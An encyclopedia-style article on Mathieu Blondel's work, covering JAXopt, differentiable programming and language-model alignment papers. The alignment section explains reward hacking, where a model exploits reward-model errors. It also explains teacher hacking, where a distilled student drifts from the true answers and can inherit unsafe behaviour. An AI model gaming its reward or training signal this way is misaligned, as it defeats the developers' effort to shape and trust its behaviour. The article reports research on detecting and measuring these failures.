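The method came with JAXopt, a library for JAX, which is a Python system for numerical computing with automatic differentiation. Blondel was JAXopt's lead developer, and a team at Google Research maintained it, although it was not an official Google product. To make an existing solver differentiable, a user writes F and adds the line `@custom_root(F)` above the solver's code. JAX then uses the implicit derivative instead of differentiating through the solver's steps. `@custom_fixed_point` does the same for fixed points. JAXopt also included ready-made solvers that ran on graphics processors, could solve many problems of the same form at once, and let users choose between implicit and unrolled differentiation.

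Development of JAXopt has ended. Google Research first put it into maintenance mode to merge it into Optax, another optimization library for JAX. Optax took over some features, including loss functions, projections and one of the solvers. The package page for the latest release, Google's *jaxopt 0.8.5* (2025), describes the library as "no longer maintained nor developed", and the same notice appears in a June 2026 copy of the repository's page on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

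Google DeepMind refers Optax users to a separate library, Optimistix, for root finding, fixed points and least squares. The library uses implicit differentiation by default, and its paper, *Optimistix* (2024), cites Blondel and colleagues for the method. It also offers a form of unrolling that saves memory by recomputing some steps. Implicit differentiation has reached other fields too. *Fitting Coarse-Grained Models to Macroscopic Experimental Data via Automatic Differentiation* (2024), a paper on simplified models of molecules, credits Blondel and colleagues with removing the complicated derivations that had made implicit differentiation hard to use.

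### The Elements of Differentiable Programming

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) covers solvers and the other program parts that need special treatment before gradients can pass through them. It defines differentiable programming as a way of programming in which software can automatically differentiate complex programs end to end, including their control flow (choices and loops) and data structures, so that gradient descent can adjust the parameters. In Blondel and Roulet's view, automatic differentiation alone isn't enough because many programs have derivatives that are zero or undefined, so the programmer has to design the program for differentiation, usually by introducing probabilities.

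The book is a graduate-level text of about 460 pages and is still a draft. The first version appeared in March 2024 and the fourth is dated 3 August 2026. Blondel's publication list includes no publisher for it. Blondel has taught a summer school course in Senegal based on the book, *Differentiable programming (June 2025)*.

The book's five parts cover mathematical fundamentals, differentiable programs such as neural networks, differentiating through programs, smoothing, and optimization algorithms. Fenchel-Young losses appear in the final chapter.

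#### Choices and loops

Suppose a program returns 10 if p ≥ 0 and 4 otherwise. At p = 1, a small change in p doesn't affect the output, so the derivative is zero. Blondel and Roulet replace the test with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ), which is about 0.731 at p = 1. The output becomes 0.731 × 10 + 0.269 × 4 ≈ 8.39, the average output of a program that picks the first branch with probability 0.731. The derivative is now about 1.18. The smoothed program has to run both branches, and here it returns a number that neither branch would produce.

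Different ways of smoothing the same program can give different results. For example, a program might return 1 if x lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. At x = 0, smoothing each comparison separately gives both a value of 0.73, and their product is 0.53. Another approach adds random noise to x and averages the output of the whole program. With logistic noise, this average is 0.46, the probability that the noisy x stays between the limits. The results differ because the first approach treats the two comparisons as independent, although both depend on the same x. With little smoothing, both approaches come close to the correct output of 1.

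A loop with a fixed number of rounds is easy to differentiate because it is a long chain of steps. A loop that runs until some test succeeds is more difficult, because the test is another hard choice. Blondel and Roulet limit the number of rounds and turn the test into a probability of stopping. For example, Newton's method for the square root of 2, starting from 1, produces 1, 1.5 and 1.4167. If the probabilities of stopping on reaching these values are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the overall probabilities of ending at them are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The smoothed output is the weighted average, 1.41, which has a useful derivative with respect to the error tolerance in the stopping test.

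#### Smoothing and optimization

The part on smoothing connects two techniques. One adds a regularizer to an optimization problem, as in the methods for sorting and for Fenchel-Young losses. The other averages a function over random noise. They can give the same result. For example, if a program adds Gumbel noise to scores of 2 and 1, the first score stays larger with probability 0.73, which is also its softmax probability.

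In the chapter on optimization, Blondel and Roulet show when implicit differentiation is unnecessary. In the penalty example, the smallest value of f at θ = 0.5 is 1.5. To find how this value changes with θ, one can hold x fixed at 2, because the slope in x is zero at the minimum, so a small shift in x has almost no effect on f. The derivative is then x²/2 = 2. Such results are called envelope theorems. They also explain why the gradient of a Fenchel-Young loss is so simple. The particle experiment measured positions rather than total energy for the same reason, since the derivative of the energy needs neither method.

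Backpropagation is a case of implicit differentiation. Suppose a program computes s₁ = 2w and then s₂ = 3s₁. Its results satisfy the conditions s₁ − 2w = 0 and s₂ − 3s₁ = 0, and implicit differentiation turns these conditions into a linear system. Each condition involves only the current result and earlier quantities, so the system can be solved one line at a time, starting from the end. This gives the derivatives of s₂ with respect to s₂, s₁ and w, which are 1, 3 and 6. Backpropagation computes the same numbers in the same order.

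## Language model alignment: online AI feedback, decoding-time realignment and later work

Blondel's papers on aligning language models use the same regularized choice that underlies softmax, but with whole answers as the options. A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Developers train it first to predict text and then to imitate example answers, which produces the reference model. They then train it on preferences, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

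Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to reproduce people's choices between pairs of answers. A score difference of 1 means that people should choose the higher-scoring answer with probability 0.73. Developers then train the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' distributions over answers are apart. If β is too large, the model barely changes. If it is too small, the model may exploit errors in the reward model and lose other abilities, such as writing coherent text. This is known as reward hacking.

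If π can be any probability distribution, the best solution has a formula:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of answer y, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The solution changes these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40 at β = 1, or to 0.35 and 0.65 at β = 0.5.

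Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a question. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so the loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ needs only the two language models:

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

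where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 at the start, when the two models are identical. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers it to 0.63.

### Online AI feedback

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, often written by a different model. As training changes the model, its own answers can become less and less like those in the set. In early 2024, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, proposed collecting the preferences during training. Shangmin Guo had the idea, and Blondel and Johan Ferret supervised the work and helped write the paper. Each training step works as follows:

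1. The current model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A second language model, the annotator, compares them in both orders, and the program averages the scores so that the order doesn't matter.
3. The program updates the model with the gradient of the DPO loss, or of a similar loss.

Sampling two answers and choosing the preferred one are both discrete steps. Blondel's earlier methods would smooth such steps, but here the program treats the answers and the choice as fixed data and doesn't differentiate through them.

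The experiments used PaLM 2, a family of Google models that is now several generations old. The smallest version was the model in training and the large version was the annotator. Human raters compared the results with offline DPO, which had learned from existing human preferences:

| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% |
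| Helpful answers | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% |
| Harmless answers | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% |

Two other losses also did much better with online feedback. On summarization, offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. The online model wrote longer answers, which raters tend to favour, but it also scored higher among answers of similar length. The annotator's instructions could control the length. Instructions to favour "helpful and very short" answers cut the average length from about 120 tokens to 40 and the quality score from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, just above the reference model's 3.19.

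Because the online version in these comparisons had both fresh answers and a different judge, Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with smaller annotators. The table shows how often Gemini Pro, another Google model, preferred online DPO to each alternative. RLAIF is RLHF with a reward model trained on an AI's preferences, here those of the large PaLM 2.

| Annotator | Reference model | Offline DPO | RLAIF | RLHF |
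|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as the trained model | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Small | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| Large | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

Fresh feedback from an annotator the same size as the model helped, but not enough to beat offline DPO. The annotator's strength can't fully explain the results either, since RLAIF used feedback from the same large model and still performed worse. The annotator also doesn't have to be stronger than the model it trains. In a helpfulness test, a PaLM 2 model trained with feedback from the smallest PaLM 2, one size below it, beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

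#### What explains the gain

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, attributed most of the benefit of AI feedback to the common practice of fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and then taking feedback from a stronger one, GPT-4. In their experiments, this feedback raised win rates by more than ten points for most models. But fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers worked as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that brought little or no gain.

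They used DPO on pairs collected in advance, so they did not test online feedback. Their result does suggest comparing against a small model fine-tuned directly on the large annotator's answers, which Guo and colleagues did not do in their main experiments. Another of their findings weakens the case for training a model on its own answers. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1 percent with pairs that included its own answers, and 68.5 percent when answers from the weaker Llama 7B replaced them.

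A Google DeepMind team without Blondel ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, May 2024). Both methods used the same preference pairs. The offline method learned from them directly, while the online method used them to train a model that judged newly generated answers. Online training generally gave better results on all four datasets at the same KL divergence from the reference model. More varied or higher-quality offline data did not convincingly explain the gap, and larger models did not close it. The offline models were better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good answers. Offline training improved when the pairs came from a model close to the starting one, which resembles the first stage of online training.

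A later method, *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), does better than online DPO by getting more information from the annotator. The annotator scores each answer, and the model then trains on its own answers, with more weight on those that score above average. The table shows win rates over the reference model, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

| Method | Summaries | Helpful | Harmless |
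|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.17% | 81.34% | 77.91% |
| Online DPO | 78.47% | 89.77% | 83.55% |
| Fine-tuning on the best-scoring answers | 98.07% | 88.26% | 84.37% |
| Direct Advantage Regression | 98.27% | 92.67% | 85.84% |

The experiment confirms that online DPO outperforms offline DPO with a different family of models. The large gain on summaries doesn't depend on the new weighting, because fine-tuning on the best-scoring answers did almost as well, though it produced much longer summaries. On the other two tasks, the new method beat online DPO by only two to three points.

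### Changing the strength of alignment after training

The right β is hard to know in advance, and trying several values normally means training a model for each. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), with Blondel as last author, introduced a method that approximates the effect of other values while the model generates text.

The method follows from the formula for the best solution. Dividing β by a number λ raises the factor exp(r(y)/β) to the power λ. That factor is proportional to π(y)/π_ref(y), the ratio between the aligned model and the reference model, so the reward is no longer needed:

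π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ = π(y)^λ × π_ref(y)^(1−λ)

This is a geometric mixture, a product of the two models' probabilities, each raised to a power, where the powers sum to one. In the two-answer example, the aligned model at β = 1 has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. With λ = 2, the mixture gives 0.35 and 0.65, the same probabilities as training at β = 0.5.

A real model has far too many possible answers to compute the mixture over all of them. Liu and colleagues apply it to one token at a time, using the scores that each model assigns to the possible next tokens:

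next-token probabilities = softmax[λ h_aligned + (1 − λ) h_ref]

Suppose the reference model gives two possible tokens scores of (2, 0) and the aligned model gives them scores of (0, 2). The first token has a probability of 0.88 at λ = 0 (the reference model) and 0.12 at λ = 1 (the aligned model). At λ = 2, the combined scores are (−2, 4) and the first token's probability falls to 0.002.

The token rule is only approximate because it doesn't account for what can follow each token. Suppose both models are equally likely to start an answer with A or B. A has only one continuation, while B has two. The reference model gives B's two continuations equal probability, but the aligned model gives the better one a probability of 0.9. At λ = 2, the exact mixture starts with B 62 percent of the time, since B can lead to a much better answer. The token rule stays at 50 percent because the two models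 have the same probabilities at the first step. Another source of error is that a trained model only approximates the best solution in the formula.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model at β = 0.1, used the token rule to imitate strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and also retrained a model at each strength. On 1,000 test posts, with PaLM 2 as judge, the imitations and the retrained models generally performed alike, even at λ = 10. With both methods, a penalty weaker than 0.1 produced better summaries.

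Running two models for every token doubles the time and memory needed to write an answer. A developer can avoid this in daily use by applying the method only to find a promising strength, then retraining once at that strength. Averaging the two models' parameters also avoids it but gives worse results.

High values of λ can damage the text. When Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned against the crime, but its words began to run together. In another example, a model had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding anything. It invented content at a very low λ, kept to the arguments at λ = 2, and copied them word for word with stray characters in between at λ = 5.

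### Teacher hacking

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. Because the teacher is imperfect, the student could become more like it while getting worse at the task. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), with Blondel again as last author, named this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. They say it occurs when the student's distance to the teacher keeps falling during training while its distance to the true distribution of answers rises. In ordinary overfitting, the student would stop improving even at imitating the teacher on new prompts.

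The true distribution is normally unknown, so the researchers used a third model, the oracle, in its place. The oracle had 3 billion parameters, and in the main experiment the teacher had 800 million and the student 250 million. The researchers first trained the teacher and student on a small set of the oracle's answers. They then trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on 200,000 prompts asking for summaries of news articles. On prompts held out from training, they measured the student's distance to the teacher and to the oracle.

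They trained some students on a fixed set of the teacher's answers for 50 epochs (passes through the data). These students kept getting closer to the teacher, but their distance to the oracle first fell and then rose. This rise did not happen when the teacher or the student generated new answers in every epoch. One to three epochs on fixed data were also harmless.

The researchers identified a lack of diversity in the data as the main cause. To test this, they used only a fifth of the prompts but five answers to each, which kept the total number of answers the same. The student's distance to the teacher hardly changed, but its distance to the oracle increased. Enlarging the fixed set to two or three answers per prompt reduced the problem.

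Developers have no oracle in practice, but they may be able to detect teacher hacking from the student's distance to the teacher. With fresh answers, this distance fell along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but with fixed data it departed from that line when teacher hacking appeared. All the models in these experiments were small, and the oracle was also a language model, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

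Song and Zheng (2026) report in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that training on the student's own answers has since become more common. They point out that even a capable teacher can mislead the student when it has to continue from the student's mistake, so fresh data do not remove every problem with an imperfect teacher.

### Can a next-token model plan ahead?

A language model picks one token at a time, but the quality of an answer depends on the whole. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) compares next-token models with energy-based models, which score entire answers. The best solution in RLHF is an energy-based model that scores an answer by dividing its reward by β and adding the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. Turning these scores into probabilities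 requires a sum over every possible answer. With 1,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10³⁰ possible answers of ten tokens.

Blondel and colleagues showed how to convert one kind of model into the other. If r(s, y) is the part of the reward that comes from adding token y to the text s, the next-token model needs the score

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

where V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over all tokens that could come next. V is a smoothed maximum, like the one in the knapsack method, and it measures the value of everything that could follow. For a token that ends the answer, V is zero.

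Suppose all answers have two tokens. The first token has a reward of 1 if it is A and 0 if it is B. After A, both possible second tokens have a reward of 0, so V = log 2 = 0.69. After B, one has a reward of 3 and the other 0, so V = log(e³ + 1) = 3.05. Adding the first token's reward to V gives scores of q = 1.69 for A and 3.05 for B, and softmax then gives B a probability of 0.80. Applying softmax to the total rewards of all four complete answers gives the same probability. With the immediate rewards alone, B would have a probability of 0.27.

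A next-token model with the right scores therefore accounts for later tokens, although it writes one token at a time. Computing V explicitly would take as long as listing all the answers, but training on examples doesn't require this. Blondel and colleagues proved that both kinds of model have the same minimum loss on such data, and that a next-token model that reaches it has V built into its scores. Bachmann and Nagarajan had argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted and causes failures in planning. Blondel and colleagues replied that the difficulty lies in reaching the minimum of the training objective, not in the objective itself.

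That difficulty is considerable. The proof allows q to be any function, as if the model had a separate adjustable number for every possible text and next token, but a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has to produce all these scores from a limited set of shared parameters. It must also estimate the value of all possible continuations from only the text so far. Training may stop before it reaches the best parameters, or the network may be unable to represent the right scores.

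Blondel and colleagues showed that if no score is wrong by more than ε and answers have at most T tokens, the KL divergence between the two models is at most 2Tε. An error of 0.01 allows a divergence of up to 2 for answers of 100 tokens, and up to 20 for answers of 1,000. A large enough transformer can make ε as small as desired, but training may not find it. In experiments with tiny models, where the researchers could compute every sum exactly, both kinds of model reached the same minimum, and their losses were close throughout training. It is still unknown whether q is harder to learn than the reward, or how much a model gains from writing out its reasoning first.

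According to the plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* on the conference website, a model that learns to predict the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response. No trained model predicts perfectly, so the paper's proof does not show how far any existing chatbot plans ahead.

### Published views on safety

Blondel's published statements on safety are short, written with co-authors, and appear in impact statements, which are notes on a paper's consequences for society. Guo and colleagues wrote that online AI feedback could reduce the human effort needed for alignment, but that because it relies on AI judgments, it must be part of a wider approach to responsible and safe AI. Liu and colleagues placed their method among techniques for making models friendly, safe and harmless. Tiapkin and colleagues warned more specifically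 that teacher hacking can pass unsafe behaviour from teacher to student. For the paper on energy-based models, Blondel and colleagues foresaw no specific ethical or social implications.

Blondel's publication list has no paper mainly about AI risk or governance, and a web search found no talks or posts by Blondel on these subjects. The list includes the technical reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 4 models but credits both to their teams, so it does not show what Blondel contributed.
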